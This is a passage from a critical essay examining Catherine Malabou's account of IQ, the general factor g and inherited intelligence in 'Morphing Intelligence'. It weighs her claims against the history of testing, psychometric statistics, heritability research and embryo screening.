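# Catherine Malabou's critique of IQ and inherited intelligence in Morphing Intelligence

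## How, according to Malabou, did intelligence become a single inherited quantity?

*Morphing Intelligence* (2019), by the French philosopher Catherine Malabou, is a history of the concept of intelligence, from the first mental tests to computer chips modelled on the brain. Malabou became known for her work on plasticity, a brain's capacity to receive and give itself new form. She was a professor at Kingston University in London when Fournier (2018) reviewed the French edition in *Intelligence, Still Artificial*. The book grew out of three lectures she gave at the University of California, Irvine, in May 2015. Presses Universitaires de France published it in 2017, and Columbia University Press published Carolyn Shread's translation in 2019.

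Malabou divides the history into three "metamorphoses", her word for large changes in what people have taken intelligence to be (pp. 14–16). In the first, genetic fate, psychologists made intelligence a measurable quantity and biologists looked for its genes. The second is epigenesis, development in which structure forms step by step through interaction with the environment. She dates its rise in biology to the early twenty-first century and finds the same idea in adaptive chips. The third, automatism, is a future age in which no firm border separates natural from artificial intelligence. Her first chapter, "g: Intelligence and Genetic Fate", takes up philosophers' old complaint that psychologists measured intelligence but never managed to say what it was. She writes, "It was as if intelligence existed without having to be" (p. 2).

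Malabou finds two sources for the modern concept of intelligence (p. 17). One is Francis Galton, the English polymath who founded eugenics, the programme of improving a population by controlling who has children. The other is experimental psychology, above all the work of Alfred Binet in Paris. She grants that the two had different, perhaps even contradictory, aims, but argues that both saw intelligence as a set of measurable characteristics, unequal from one person to the next.

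### Galton counts the relatives of eminent men

Galton, a cousin of Charles Darwin, published *Hereditary Genius*, his book on inherited talent, in 1869. He explained there that by "genius" he meant only an ability that was "exceptionally high, and at the same time inborn". Malabou stresses the choice of word (p. 21), because "ability" allows for the influence of education while "genius" excludes it. She presents Galton as hesitating between the two words in 1869, but the passage she quotes comes from a preface he added in 1892, where he regretted his title and wished he could change it to *Hereditary Ability*. The wrong date does not undermine her point, since he never gave up the claim that the ability was inborn.

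Galton had no test, so he relied on reputation, calling a man "eminent" if his reputation put him at about one in 4,000. He listed judges, statesmen, commanders, writers, scientists, poets, artists, clergymen, oarsmen and north-country wrestlers, and searched for eminent men among their relatives. He found nearly 1,000 eminent men in 300 families and ranked 415 of them as illustrious or close to it. He then calculated the odds that a man would be eminent, given only his kinship to an illustrious man.

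| Relation to an illustrious man | Galton's odds of eminence |
|---|---|
| Son | 1 in 4 |
| Father | 1 in 6 |
| Brother | 1 in 7 |
| Grandfather | 1 in 25 |
| Grandson | 1 in 29 |
| Uncle or nephew | 1 in 40 |
| First cousin | 1 in 100 |
| Other kin at the same distance as cousins | about 1 in 200 |

By this reckoning the son of an illustrious man was nearly a thousand times as likely as a stranger to become eminent.

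Galton's figures are rough, because he tired of counting all the relatives of his illustrious men and fell back on estimated averages. Eminence was rarer among more distant relatives, but heredity isn't the only possible explanation, since cousins also get less benefit than sons from a man's money, connections and training. Galton partly admitted this. His artists had 89 eminent sons per hundred families against a general average of 48, which he attributed partly to the professional training that a painter's or musician's son receives. He left out engineers because their success depended so heavily on early opportunities.

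Malabou reports the counting (p. 23) and Galton's verdict that nature far outweighs nurture among people of the same rank and country, but she objects on other grounds. An ability so general that it has no content can be measured by little except its results, so Galton took social and professional success as the best proof of intelligence (p. 22). Malabou blurs the chronology when she writes that he assessed general ability by eyesight, strength of grip and reaction time, and that success then confirmed these signs. Galton took such measurements in a laboratory that he opened in 1884, and his 1892 summary of the data and argument of *Hereditary Genius* mentions no sensory test. The correction helps her case, because in the 1869 book Galton used reputation as his only measure of ability and also used ability to explain reputation.

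The chapter also makes a weaker argument from etymology. "Genius", "genetics" and "general" all go back to the Greek *genos* and the Latin *genus*, and Malabou finds it telling that a "general" intelligence should belong in high degree only to a few (p. 20). But psychologists call an ability general because it helps with many kinds of task, and such an ability can, without contradiction, vary among people as much as height does.

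Galton moved on from inherited talent to breeding. In 1869 he asked whether judicious marriages over several generations might produce a highly gifted race, and in 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" (page 18 of the Columbia edition mistakenly gives the date as 1833). Drawing on the historian Laurence Perbal, Malabou reports that between 1907 and 1940 thirty-five American states, two Canadian provinces, Germany, Switzerland, Estonia, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden passed laws for the voluntary or forced sterilisation of people with supposedly hereditary defects (p. 25). She gives figures of some 30,000 sterilisations for the United States and close to 400,000 for Germany.

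*Biographies of a Scientific Subject*, a historian's survey of intelligence testing (Mülberger, 2020), puts the number of compulsory sterilisations in the United States at around 70,000 and links them to a 1927 Supreme Court ruling. Malabou's lower figure probably covers only the years up to about 1940, because the practice formally continued after 1950. If so, she understates the harm by more than half, but this hardly weakens her case.

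Malabou's conclusion goes well beyond these facts. She writes that the very notion of an intelligence test "seems destined forever to retain the secret trace" of racial selection (p. 26). The laws are evidence of what governments did in the name of heredity, but to show that every later test carries the trace, she needs a link between Galton's programme and the Paris schools where Binet worked.

### Binet, Simon and the struggling pupils

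In 1904 the French minister of public instruction set up a commission on children who could not follow ordinary lessons. Malabou says Binet headed it (p. 18), but Mülberger describes him as the member whose job was to find a technical way of identifying the children. Binet and the physician Théodore Simon produced a first scale in 1905. Its thirty tasks included saying how a poppy and blood are alike, putting weights in order, and working out how a folded sheet of paper with a piece cut from it would look when opened.

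In 1908 Binet and Simon arranged the tasks by age. They assigned a task to an age if at least three-quarters of children that age passed it, and a child's "mental age" was the level he or she could reach. A nine-year-old who managed only the tasks for seven-year-olds counted as retarded. Binet's last version, finished in 1911, began at age three with pointing to one's nose, eyes and mouth.

Malabou accepts that the scale was meant to help children. The Republic had made schooling compulsory, and the scale was to identify those who needed special teaching so that they too could benefit (p. 18). Binet and Simon (1911) support this account in *La mesure du développement de l'intelligence chez les jeunes enfants*, where they present their booklet as the companion to another on classes for backward children. According to the historian Alexandre Klein, they had observed pupils in such classes even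 before the law of 15 April 1909 provided for them. Binet also refused to treat a low score as permanent. In 1909 he protested against the "brutal pessimism" of philosophers who took intelligence for a fixed quantity (quoted on Fandom's psychology wiki).

Malabou oversimplifies Binet's view when she adds that his approach "assumes no innatism" (p. 28). According to New Learning Online's *Binet's Intelligence Test*, he believed that his test could distinguish innate intelligence from what a person had learned. But Binet did not support hereditarianism, the view that differences in intelligence between people are mainly inherited and hard to change, since one can believe that some ability is innate and also that teaching can raise it. Still, later hereditarians could build on a test meant to measure intelligence separately from schooling.

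Her statement that neither school refers to the other by name (p. 17) is also hard to believe. Binet tried sensory tests like Galton's. According to the introduction to the English text of his 1905 paper, *New Methods for the Diagnosis of Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, he argued in the 1890s that differences in intelligence show up in complex processes such as memory, imagination and comprehension. The relationship looks more like a disagreement about method between people who knew of each other's work than the silent affinity Malabou sees.

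Another slip concerns a central point of the chapter. Malabou repeats the story, hedged with "was said to have", that Binet, when asked for a definition, replied "Intelligence is what my test measures" (p. 39). Historians usually trace the saying to the American psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. Binet did try to say what he was measuring. At first he named understanding, judgement and reasoning, and by 1909, as Mülberger reports, he named understanding, invention, direction and correction. Malabou herself gives a similar list on page 28. A critic may find these answers vague, but the charge of measuring something without defining it fits Boring much better than Binet.

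### From mental age to IQ

In 1912 the German psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age. Multiplied by 100, the result is the intelligence quotient, or IQ. A ten-year-old with a mental age of eight scores 8 ÷ 10 × 100 = 80. A delay of two years is serious at the age of four (a score of 50) but slight at twelve (a score of 83), a difference that a plain count of years hides. Malabou misdescribes this ratio of two ages when she calls the quotient an average of different abilities (p. 20).

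The ratio of mental age to actual age doesn't work for adults, because mental age stops rising as they get older. Testers now compare each person with others of the same age. They set the average at 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, at 15, so about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. About 5 per cent score 125 or more, which is at least 1.67 standard deviations above the average. (Malabou writes on page 31 that 5 per cent would receive 125, but she should have written 125 or more.) A score of 80, which under the ratio meant that a ten-year-old was two years behind, now means that about 9 per cent of people score lower.

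The French scale had already reached America by Stern's time. Henry Goddard, who ran a research laboratory at a New Jersey school for children then labelled feeble-minded, recalled in his introduction to the English edition of Binet and Simon's papers that the 1905 volume arrived early in 1906. He used a translated version on the school's pupils and coined the word "moron", from Greek, for people with low scores. Lewis Terman of Stanford University enlarged the scale to ninety items and published it in 1916 as the Stanford-Binet, with his book *The measurement of intelligence* as its manual. Mülberger writes that Terman promoted the idea that IQ stays constant whatever a child's age, schooling or surroundings. In 1917 he and Goddard helped Robert Yerkes prepare group tests for the US Army, which gave them to about 1.75 million recruits. Yerkes reported racial differences in the scores, and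 several historians say his report influenced the Immigration Restriction Act of 1924.

In Malabou's brief account (p. 30), research moved to the United States after Binet's death in 1911 and then back across the Atlantic to England, where Charles Spearman and Cyril Burt developed *g*, the general factor, which summarises the tendency of scores on different mental tests to rise and fall together. But Spearman proposed *g* in a 1904 paper, as her own endnote records (p. 170), a year before the first Binet-Simon scale existed. *g* therefore cannot be something that Anglo-American psychologists made out of a corrupted French test. It began as a separate theory. Hereditarians later combined it with Binet's scale, and it gave them a reason to think that the number the scale produced for each child measured one thing.

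### Was the tool ever neutral?

Malabou takes most of this history from *The Mismeasure of Man*, first published in 1981, by the American palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. Gould attributed the misuse of intelligence tests to two errors by testers. These were hereditarianism and reification, which means treating a score or a statistical summary as a real thing inside the head. "American psychologists perverted Binet's intention," he wrote, in a passage that Malabou quotes (p. 27), and he insisted that misuse was not inherent in the idea of testing.

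Malabou largely agrees with Gould. Like him, she holds that hereditarianism was "not present in Binet and Simon's work" (p. 30), and she thinks it did more damage than the other of the two errors Gould identifies (p. 31). Erkan's review, also titled *Morphing Intelligence*, cites page 30 for the claim that she criticizes Binet and Simon for an early hereditarianism, but she writes the opposite there. Fournier more accurately reports that she separates Binet from eugenics and instead questions the normative aim of his work.

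Malabou disagrees with Gould about that normative aim. She first cites the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who remarked that intelligence as Binet and Simon conceived it "is essentially a value-judgment" (p. 19). Piaget thought their scale graded results without capturing the mental operations behind them. Malabou concludes that with Binet, as with Galton, "judgment overrides observation".

The 1911 booklet allows a check on this. In the test that Binet and Simon valued most, they showed a child a picture. The youngest children listed what they saw ("a man, a bed"), seven-year-olds described what was going on, and older children interpreted it ("a prisoner"). Binet and Simon ranked interpretation highest because only the older children did it, though they conceded that an observer hostile to all theory would prefer plain description, which is less open to error. So observation did come first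 here, and the value judgement lies in the premise that whatever comes later in childhood is better.

But Binet and Simon also recall an adult, whom they knew to be a fool, who announced that one of the scenes took place in February. He had interpreted the scene, which placed him above a seven-year-old on the scale. Binet and Simon still found him lacking in judgement, which no table of ages could have shown. Piaget's remark fits this case well, but it gives less reason to liken Binet to Galton, because Galton judged men by their fame, while Binet compared a child with others of the same age.

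Malabou's second piece of evidence is a preface Simon wrote for a later edition of the same booklet. In it he praised Terman and reported that children with high quotients also form a physical elite and come from particularly healthy families. He offered this to the eugenicists as a new argument for their undertakings (pp. 32–33). He added that the tests put human inequality "on a basis other than that of a vague sentiment". Malabou asks how anyone can then maintain that the test was a neutral measuring tool with a purely pedagogic value.

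The answer depends on when Simon wrote his preface, and Malabou's references are muddled. She dates the booklet to 1907 and the preface to 1921, but the booklet appeared in 1911, without a preface by Simon. In one note she places the preface in *A Method of Measuring the Development*, an English translation of 1913, and in another she cites a French edition of 1954. In the preface Simon discusses Terman's book on the intelligence of schoolchildren, which came out in 1919, so he was writing at least eight years after Binet's death. The date of 1921 is possible but unconfirmed.

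Of all the slips in the chapter, this one matters most to Malabou's dispute with Gould. His claim was about what Binet intended in 1905, and nothing Simon wrote after 1919 can settle that. But Simon's preface does undermine Gould's story that American psychologists perverted a French tool. If they had, Simon, as the surviving co-author, should have objected, yet he had seen Terman's results and was delighted with them.

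Malabou could in any case have made her point without Simon. Mülberger argues that a test is never neutral, because its makers build into it their theories and their plans for intervening in people's lives. The 1905 scale served to move some children from ordinary classes into special ones, however kindly Binet felt towards them. But ranking children for the school authorities is different from believing that their rank is inborn and permanent. Malabou and Gould agree that Goddard and Terman added that belief.

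## Do the statistics of g and the genetics of IQ support her verdict?

In the next part of her chapter (pp. 30–38), Malabou attacks the belief that a child's rank is inborn and permanent. She argues that psychologists defend IQ by saying it measures *g*, and defend *g* by saying it justifies IQ tests, which she calls a "reifying tautology" (p. 31). She calls *g* "a scientific hoax" and says the "intelligence gene" that was supposed to prove its existence was never found (p. 36). In her view, the Human Genome Project, whose leaders announced in April 2003 that they had sequenced human DNA, then ended the "genetic paradigm" (p. 37).

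Malabou conflates three questions: whether *g* is real, whether people inherit their differences in intelligence, and whether inheritance makes those differences permanent. The answers don't depend on one another. A decathlon score adds up ten events and doesn't correspond to any single organ, yet athletes may inherit much of what raises it. Phenylketonuria is an inherited disease that damages the brain, but a special diet begun soon after birth can prevent the damage. Malabou recognises that inherited traits need not be permanent when she criticises hereditarians for equating "heritable" with "inevitable" (p. 30). But a few pages later she treats the failure to find a gene as the end of genetic fate, as though ending that fate required disproving inheritance.

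### Spearman's arithmetic

Malabou's description of *g* as the result of correlations "between physical and mental development" (p. 30) is misleading. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks in different subjects with one another and with their ability to tell apart tones, shades and weights. His successors mostly worked with correlations between mental tests. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise or fall together.

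Spearman supposed that each test score has two parts, one due to a general factor, *g*, and one specific to the test. A test's "loading" is its correlation with *g*. If the specific parts are uncorrelated with one another, two tests can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would therefore have these six correlations: 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42.

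| Pair of tests | Product of loadings | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.9 × 0.7 | 0.63 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.8 × 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.42 |

A researcher sees only the correlations in the last column and has to calculate the loadings from them. For test 1, she multiplies its correlations with tests 2 and 3, then divides by the correlation between those two. The loadings of tests 2 and 3 cancel out, which leaves the square of test 1's loading, 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81. The loading is therefore 0.9, and 81 per cent of the variation in test 1 is associated with the general factor.

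Four tests also allow a check, known as a tetrad. The correlation of tests 1 and 3 times that of tests 2 and 4 is 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024. The correlation of tests 1 and 4 times that of tests 2 and 3 is also 0.3024 (0.54 × 0.56), because each product contains all four loadings once. Suppose that tests 3 and 4 both demand a large vocabulary and correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.42. The correlation of tests 1 and 2 times that of tests 3 and 4 then rises from 0.3024 to 0.72 × 0.60 = 0.432, and a single factor no longer fits the correlations. Real sets of tests often fail in this way, so later psychologists added narrower factors, such as verbal and spatial ability, below *g*.

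The charge of tautology therefore fails. If people who did well on one kind of test had done no better than average on the rest, Spearman would have found no general factor. But we can't tell from the arithmetic what makes the scores correlate.

### Other ways to get the same correlations

According to Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009), in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*, the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson realised by 1914 that the data did not require a general factor. He imagined a mind with a great many small, unrelated elements, which he called bonds. Each test draws on some of them, and two tests correlate because they happen to share bonds.

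His idea can reproduce the table exactly. If the four tests draw at random on 81, 64, 49 and 36 per cent of the bonds (the squares of the loadings above), and every bond counts equally, the expected correlation between two tests is the square root of the product of their shares. For tests 1 and 2 that is √(0.81 × 0.64) = 0.72, and the other five correlations also match. Spearman's method would find a perfect *g* in this imaginary mind, even though nothing in it is general. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, therefore call the two models "statistically indistinguishable", though the models imply very different things about the brain.

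Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, two leading defenders of *g*, objected to Thomson's model on the grounds that some very narrow tests have high *g* loadings, although a narrow test should draw on few bonds. They also pointed out that brain damage sometimes destroys one particular skill, whereas the model predicts a general decline. Tredoux (2025) argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that the model merely restates Spearman's ideas from another starting point. Thomson never claimed that his model described how the mind physically works.

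A newer rival starts from child development. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compare the mind to a lake. In a healthy lake many measures may be good at once, because clean water, plants and fish support one another, and a biologist has no need to look for a single "lake factor". Mental abilities may help one another too: a better short-term memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. They call this mutualism and borrow its equation from ecology:

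dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ is the speed of its growth, Kᵢ is the ceiling it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j strengthens it. Growth stops when the ability reaches its own ceiling plus the contributions of the others, xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. If two abilities have uncorrelated ceilings that vary equally across children, and each strengthens the other with M = 0.3, their levels in adults correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or about 0.55, without any common cause.

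Direct evidence for mutualism is harder to get. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that the ability to reason about new problems and the ability to learn connections between pieces of information strengthen each other. A comment on their study, *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence*, used simulated data to dispute that conclusion. The cause of *g* therefore remains open, but "hoax" is the wrong word for it because it reliably summarizes a real pattern in test scores.

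### Gould's charge and Carroll's reply

Malabou did not work out the charge of a hoax herself. Her sentence directly follows a quotation from Gould, who called the "chimerical nature of *g*" the rotten core of the hereditarian school (p. 36). His main argument was geometrical. Each test can be drawn as an arrow from a common point, so that the higher the correlation between two tests, the smaller the angle between their arrows. Spearman in effect ran an axis through the middle of the arrows and called it *g*. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone turned the axes towards separate clusters of arrows, such as verbal and spatial tests. The general axis vanished, although the new axes described the same data equally well. Gould concluded that *g* cannot be a thing in the head, because it appears or disappears depending on the choice of axes.

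In a commentary on *The Mismeasure of Man*, the American psychologist John B. Carroll (1995) replied that Gould's account was incomplete, because Thurstone's clusters generally correlate with one another and Thurstone himself came to accept a "second-order" *g* that accounts for those correlations. Gould knew this but thought that the second-order factor explained only a small percentage of the information in the scores. Carroll called that an egregious error and estimated that such a factor typically makes up about half of what a mental test has in common with others. On reification, he agreed that factors are not physical things. He regarded them as "sources of variance", useful abstractions like gravity or mass, and treated any causal reading of them as a hypothesis to test.

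Carroll wins the statistical argument, because no choice of axes can remove the positive correlations from the table. Gould conceded this when he wrote that second-order *g* merely restates them. The charge of reification is harder to dismiss. Carroll said that factor analysts do not mistake factors for things, but van der Maas and colleagues had the impression that most researchers in the field take *g* for more than a statistical construct. Carroll also admitted that the choice of tests affects the resulting *g*, and that psychologists disagree over whether *g* is one trait or several. His reply appeared more than twenty years before Malabou's book, and her notes to the chapter do not cite it.

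If *g* were only a loop between tests and theory, it would predict nothing outside them. Ian Deary and colleagues, in *Intelligence and Educational Achievement* (2007), followed more than 70,000 English children and found a correlation of 0.81 between *g* at age eleven and overall examination results at sixteen. A critic can answer that Binet chose his tasks to sort pupils, so success at school is hardly an independent check. Job performance is a better check. Paul Sackett and colleagues, in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), put its average correlation with ability tests at 0.31, down from an older estimate of 0.51. A correlation of 0.31 means that the tests account for about a tenth of the variation in job performance. The scores are therefore not meaningless, but they are a poor basis for deciding anyone's station in life.

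### What heritability measures

None of this bears on inheritance. As Carroll stressed, factor analysis gives no information about whether genes or surroundings have more influence on a factor. For that, geneticists use heritability, the genetic variance of a trait divided by its total variance:

heritability = genetic variance ÷ (genetic variance + environmental variance)

If genetic and environmental variance are each 50, heritability is 50 ÷ 100, or 0.5. If a government then halves the environmental variance by making schools and diets more equal, heritability rises to 50 ÷ 75, or 0.67, although nobody's genes have changed. High heritability may therefore be a sign of equal opportunity, and a teacher cannot use it to work out how much a child can gain from better lessons.

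The formula assumes that genetic and environmental effects add up. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked that assumption in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), which Malabou cites (p. 37). Suppose children with one set of genes score 90 in poor schools and 110 in good ones, while children with another set score 100 in both. The first group averages ten points more than the second if all the schools are good, and ten points less if all are poor. If half of each group attends each kind of school, the two averages are equal and genes seem to make no difference. Heritability describes one population in one range of environments, so Malabou is right that it is not a fixed genetic property of a trait. But Lewontin's argument limits what the figure means and does not show that it is zero.

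Twin studies suggest that the heritability of IQ is well above zero. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, so researchers estimate heritability from how much more alike identical twins' scores are. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010) pooled data on 11,000 pairs from four countries and estimated the heritability of general ability at 41 per cent at age nine and 66 per cent at seventeen. These figures rest on the assumption that parents and teachers do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their scores.

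Average IQ scores can change greatly even when heritability is high. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, a study of Austrian test results from 2005 to 2018, puts the Flynn effect, the worldwide rise in scores since the early twentieth century, at about two to four points a decade. At three points a decade, the average rises by 15 points in fifty years, which is far too fast for genetic change to explain. The usual explanations are better schooling, nutrition and medical care. The rise has lately slowed, stopped or reversed in several countries. In the Austrian results, scores rose while the correlations between tests weakened, which is possible because IQ and *g* are not the same quantity.

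In *The Bell Curve* (1994), the psychologist Richard Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence increasingly decides who succeeds in America. In a passage that Malabou quotes (p. 35), they thought it likely that both genes and environment contributed to racial differences in scores. Heritability within groups cannot support a genetic explanation of differences between them. Lewontin's standard illustration uses seed from one mixed sack, sown in two plots, one with good soil and one with poor. Within each plot, every plant gets the same soil, so differences in height are genetic, but the difference between the plots' averages is due entirely to the soil. Malabou relies on Gould's authority instead of using this argument. She also describes the book as treating IQ as "an infallible barometer" of success, though Herrnstein and Murray reported statistical tendencies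 with many exceptions.

### From one gene to thousands of variants

Malabou writes that researchers have tried to isolate genes for behaviour but have never succeeded (p. 36). Her own main example, the work of Seymour Benzer, contradicts this. Benzer, whom the English edition calls a physician, was a physicist turned biologist who studied fruit flies. In 1971 he and Ronald Konopka traced changes in the flies' daily rhythm to a single gene. In humans, too, single mutations can cause severe intellectual disability, as in untreated phenylketonuria. The search that failed was the narrower one for a single gene that explains why healthy people score differently on IQ tests.

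The best-known candidate was IGF2R, a gene on chromosome 6. In 1998 Michael Chorney, Robert Plomin and colleagues compared children of very high IQ with children of average IQ. Malabou reports in a note that 46 per cent of the high scorers carried one variant of the gene, against 23 per cent of the average group (pp. 171–172). Even at face value, this was no "intelligence gene", since more than half of the high scorers lacked the variant and nearly a quarter of the others had it. The groups were also small, with about fifty children each. In 2002 members of the same team reported that they had not found the association in a new sample (*A Quantitative Trait Locus Not Associated With Cognitive Ability in Children*). Malabou does not mention this failed replication, which would have supported her argument better than her general remark that the gene gave no biological basis for unequal IQs.

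The Human Genome Project is weaker evidence for her. She quotes the biologist Henri Atlan, who concluded from it that "everything was not written in DNA sequences" (p. 38). That counts against the idea that DNA is a complete programme for building an organism. But the project produced a single reference sequence from a handful of donors, which can't show why one person differs from another. Geneticists have to compare many people to learn that, and the reference sequence gave them the map they needed to do so.

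In a genome-wide association study, researchers examine millions of places where people's DNA commonly differs and test each for a link with a trait. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) did this for intelligence in 269,867 people and found 205 regions of the genome linked to it, each with a tiny effect. A "polygenic score", which adds up the effects for each person, explained at most 5.2 per cent of the differences in test performance in new samples.

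Part of that prediction reflects the homes and neighbourhoods parents provide, rather than the effects of a person's own genes. Comparing siblings helps separate the two, because siblings grow up in the same family but receive different mixtures of their parents' genes. Saskia Selzam and colleagues (2019) studied fraternal twins in Britain and found that polygenic scores predicted intelligence and school achievement about 60 per cent more strongly between families than within them. Much of the gap disappeared once they took the family's social and economic position into account. But the scores still predicted some of the differences between twins in the same family, which social background cannot easily explain.

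Geneticists have since used whole genomes to include rarer variants as well. Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues, in *Estimation and Mapping of the Missing Heritability of Human Phenotypes* (2025), analysed the DNA of 347,630 people in Britain. On average across 34 traits and diseases, the variants they examined accounted for about 88 per cent of the heritability they estimated from relatives. This average is not an estimate for IQ, but it weakens the suspicion that heritability in general is an artefact of family studies.

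Malabou's inference from the missing gene therefore fails. No single gene governs height either, yet tall parents still tend to have tall children. A review of her book in The Wire repeats the inference, calling the failure of the search predictable because genes and traits do not match one to one. That is a good objection to a simple picture of genes, but thousands of small effects can still add up to a substantial inherited difference. Malabou is right that the idea of an intelligence gene was naive, but she mistakenly treats the failure to find one as the end of the genetics of intelligence.

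### Choosing embryos by predicted IQ

Malabou quotes two scholars of gifted education who wrote, "The ghost of Galton is still with us!" (p. 26). Embryo screening is a practical test of that warning. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have the DNA of several embryos read, compare the embryos' polygenic scores and choose which one to implant. In 2025 two American companies, Nucleus Genomics and Herasight, publicly offered IQ predictions as part of such a service.

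The likely gain in IQ from choosing the embryo with the highest score can be calculated from the figures above. About half of the genetic variation in a population lies between children of the same parents. If a score explains 5.2 per cent of the differences in IQ, its predictions for one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.052 ÷ 2), or about 2.4 points. On average, the best of five embryos has a predicted IQ 1.16 standard deviations above the couple's mean, a gain of 2.8 points, and the best of ten 1.54 above, a gain of 3.7. Both gains are lower in practice because the score predicts less well within families. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated an average gain of about 2.5 points, with a wide range of outcomes for any one child. Ordinary siblings differ by about 12 points on average.

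In October 2024 *The Guardian* reported that another American firm, Heliospect Genomics, had told prospective customers to expect a larger gain, of more than six IQ points, from choosing among ten embryos. By the same calculation, that would require a score that explains about 13.5 per cent of the differences in IQ and works just as well within families. Better data may make the scores more accurate, but extra embryos add little, since doubling their number from five to ten adds less than one point.

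Whether screening embryos for intelligence is eugenics depends partly on how the word is defined. Malabou notes that it now has several meanings and does not always refer to racial purification (p. 169). The practice differs from the sterilisation laws she describes because no government forces parents to screen their embryos. But it shares Galton's aim of raising inborn ability by selecting who is born, and companies can now sell that selection as a private choice. They do not need an intelligence gene to do this, because the sum of many tiny genetic effects is enough to rank embryos.

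## Why does she also reject the philosophers' defence against IQ?

Malabou attacks the tests and the search for genes, but she also rejects the reply that French philosophers had been giving psychologists for more than a century, that the tests miss what matters. Psychologists use "intelligence" for a quantity that varies between people. Philosophers prefer to speak of "intellect", the usual translation of Aristotle's *noûs*, by which they mean the understanding that anyone needs to think at all. On this view, it makes no sense to ask who has more of it (pp. 3–4). In 1986 the sociologist Edgar Morin wrote that intelligence is also what "eludes" the tests (p. 39).

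In the last part of the chapter (pp. 39–54), she compares these philosophers to a Roman *testudo*, or tortoise, a formation of soldiers who held their shields in front of them and over their heads. She argues each rank's case so forcefully that a reader can easily mistake it for her own. But she thinks the whole defence is "seriously outdated" (p. 40), although she once took part in it. In *What Should We Do with Our Brain?* (2004), she defended the living brain against comparison with machines, a position she now gives up (p. 113).

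### Five lines of defence

Henri Bergson, the best-known French philosopher of the early twentieth century, guides the philosophers' defence from outside their group. In *Time and Free Will* (1889) he argued that a larger number contains a smaller one, as ten contains six, but a strong sensation does not contain a weaker one. A sharp pain is a different experience from a dull pain, not more of the same pain. He concluded that differences of intensity are differences of quality, which cannot form a series as numbers do (p. 41).

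On 22 December 1904 Bergson and Binet clashed at a meeting of the French Philosophical Society. Malabou reports that Binet criticised Bergson's *Matter and Memory*, and that Bergson denied that anyone could rigorously measure the higher forms of mental activity (p. 42). Binet partly agreed, writing in 1905 that intellectual qualities "cannot be measured like lengths" (p. 41). But a tester can rank people without adding up units of intelligence. An IQ of 120, for example, places someone above about 91 per cent of people of the same age. Bergson's argument rules out calling that person a fifth more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, but it doesn't undermine the ranking.

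Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher and historian of the life sciences, is foremost among these philosophers. In *What is Psychology?* (2016), the English version of a lecture he gave in 1956, he asked what unites the many disciplines called psychology, and found several projects with different aims. In the most recent, the psychology of reactions and behaviour, he saw the unspoken assumption that a human being is a tool, whose vocation is "to be put in his place, to his task". He traced this assumption to 1796, when the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne noticed that observers at the telescope differed in their timings. Scientists therefore began by studying people as parts of a scientific instrument, and only later studied them as instruments for everything else.

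Canguilhem mainly questioned psychologists' authority to select people. In the Bible, Gideon uses tests to cut an army of 32,000 down to 300, but God has told him what the selection is for. Psychologists cannot find such a purpose in their own techniques, so Canguilhem asked who had chosen them to choose others. The psychologist Paul Guillaume had taken people's wariness when sitting a test as a sign that the test works. Canguilhem thought these people resented being treated like insects by someone with no recognised authority to tell them what they are.

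Canguilhem mentions the police only in his closing joke, that a psychologist who leaves the Sorbonne can walk uphill to the Panthéon, where France buries its great men, or downhill to police headquarters. Malabou turns the joke into a general claim. She writes "Psychology is nothing but policing" on the front row's shields (p. 42) and says that people have "only ever" measured intelligence for surveillance and normalisation (p. 45). She also widens his target. He attributed the idea of the human tool to "a biological psychology of behavior", but her quotation makes it the principle of psychology as such (p. 44). *Synopsis of Georges Canguilhem, ‘Qu’est-ce que la psychologie?’*, from CRMEP, a research centre at Kingston University, supports the narrower reading and identifies the target as behaviourism. A state that fills posts by merit instead of birth needs some way to judge merit, but Malabou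 leaves out Canguilhem's remark that expert assessment spread partly because people demanded equality.

The second row covers biopolitics, Michel Foucault's term for the power governments exercise over the life of whole populations. The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben traced a science of policing that has since become biopolitics back to Galton's work (p. 47). Malabou extends the idea to intelligence tests, which she counts among the modern techniques to "make them talk" (p. 48). The passage she borrows from Foucault describes how doctors drew confessions from people about sex. It fits the tests badly, because a child who puts five weights in order isn't confessing anything. Population management fits better, given the US Army's mass testing of recruits and the sterilisation laws.

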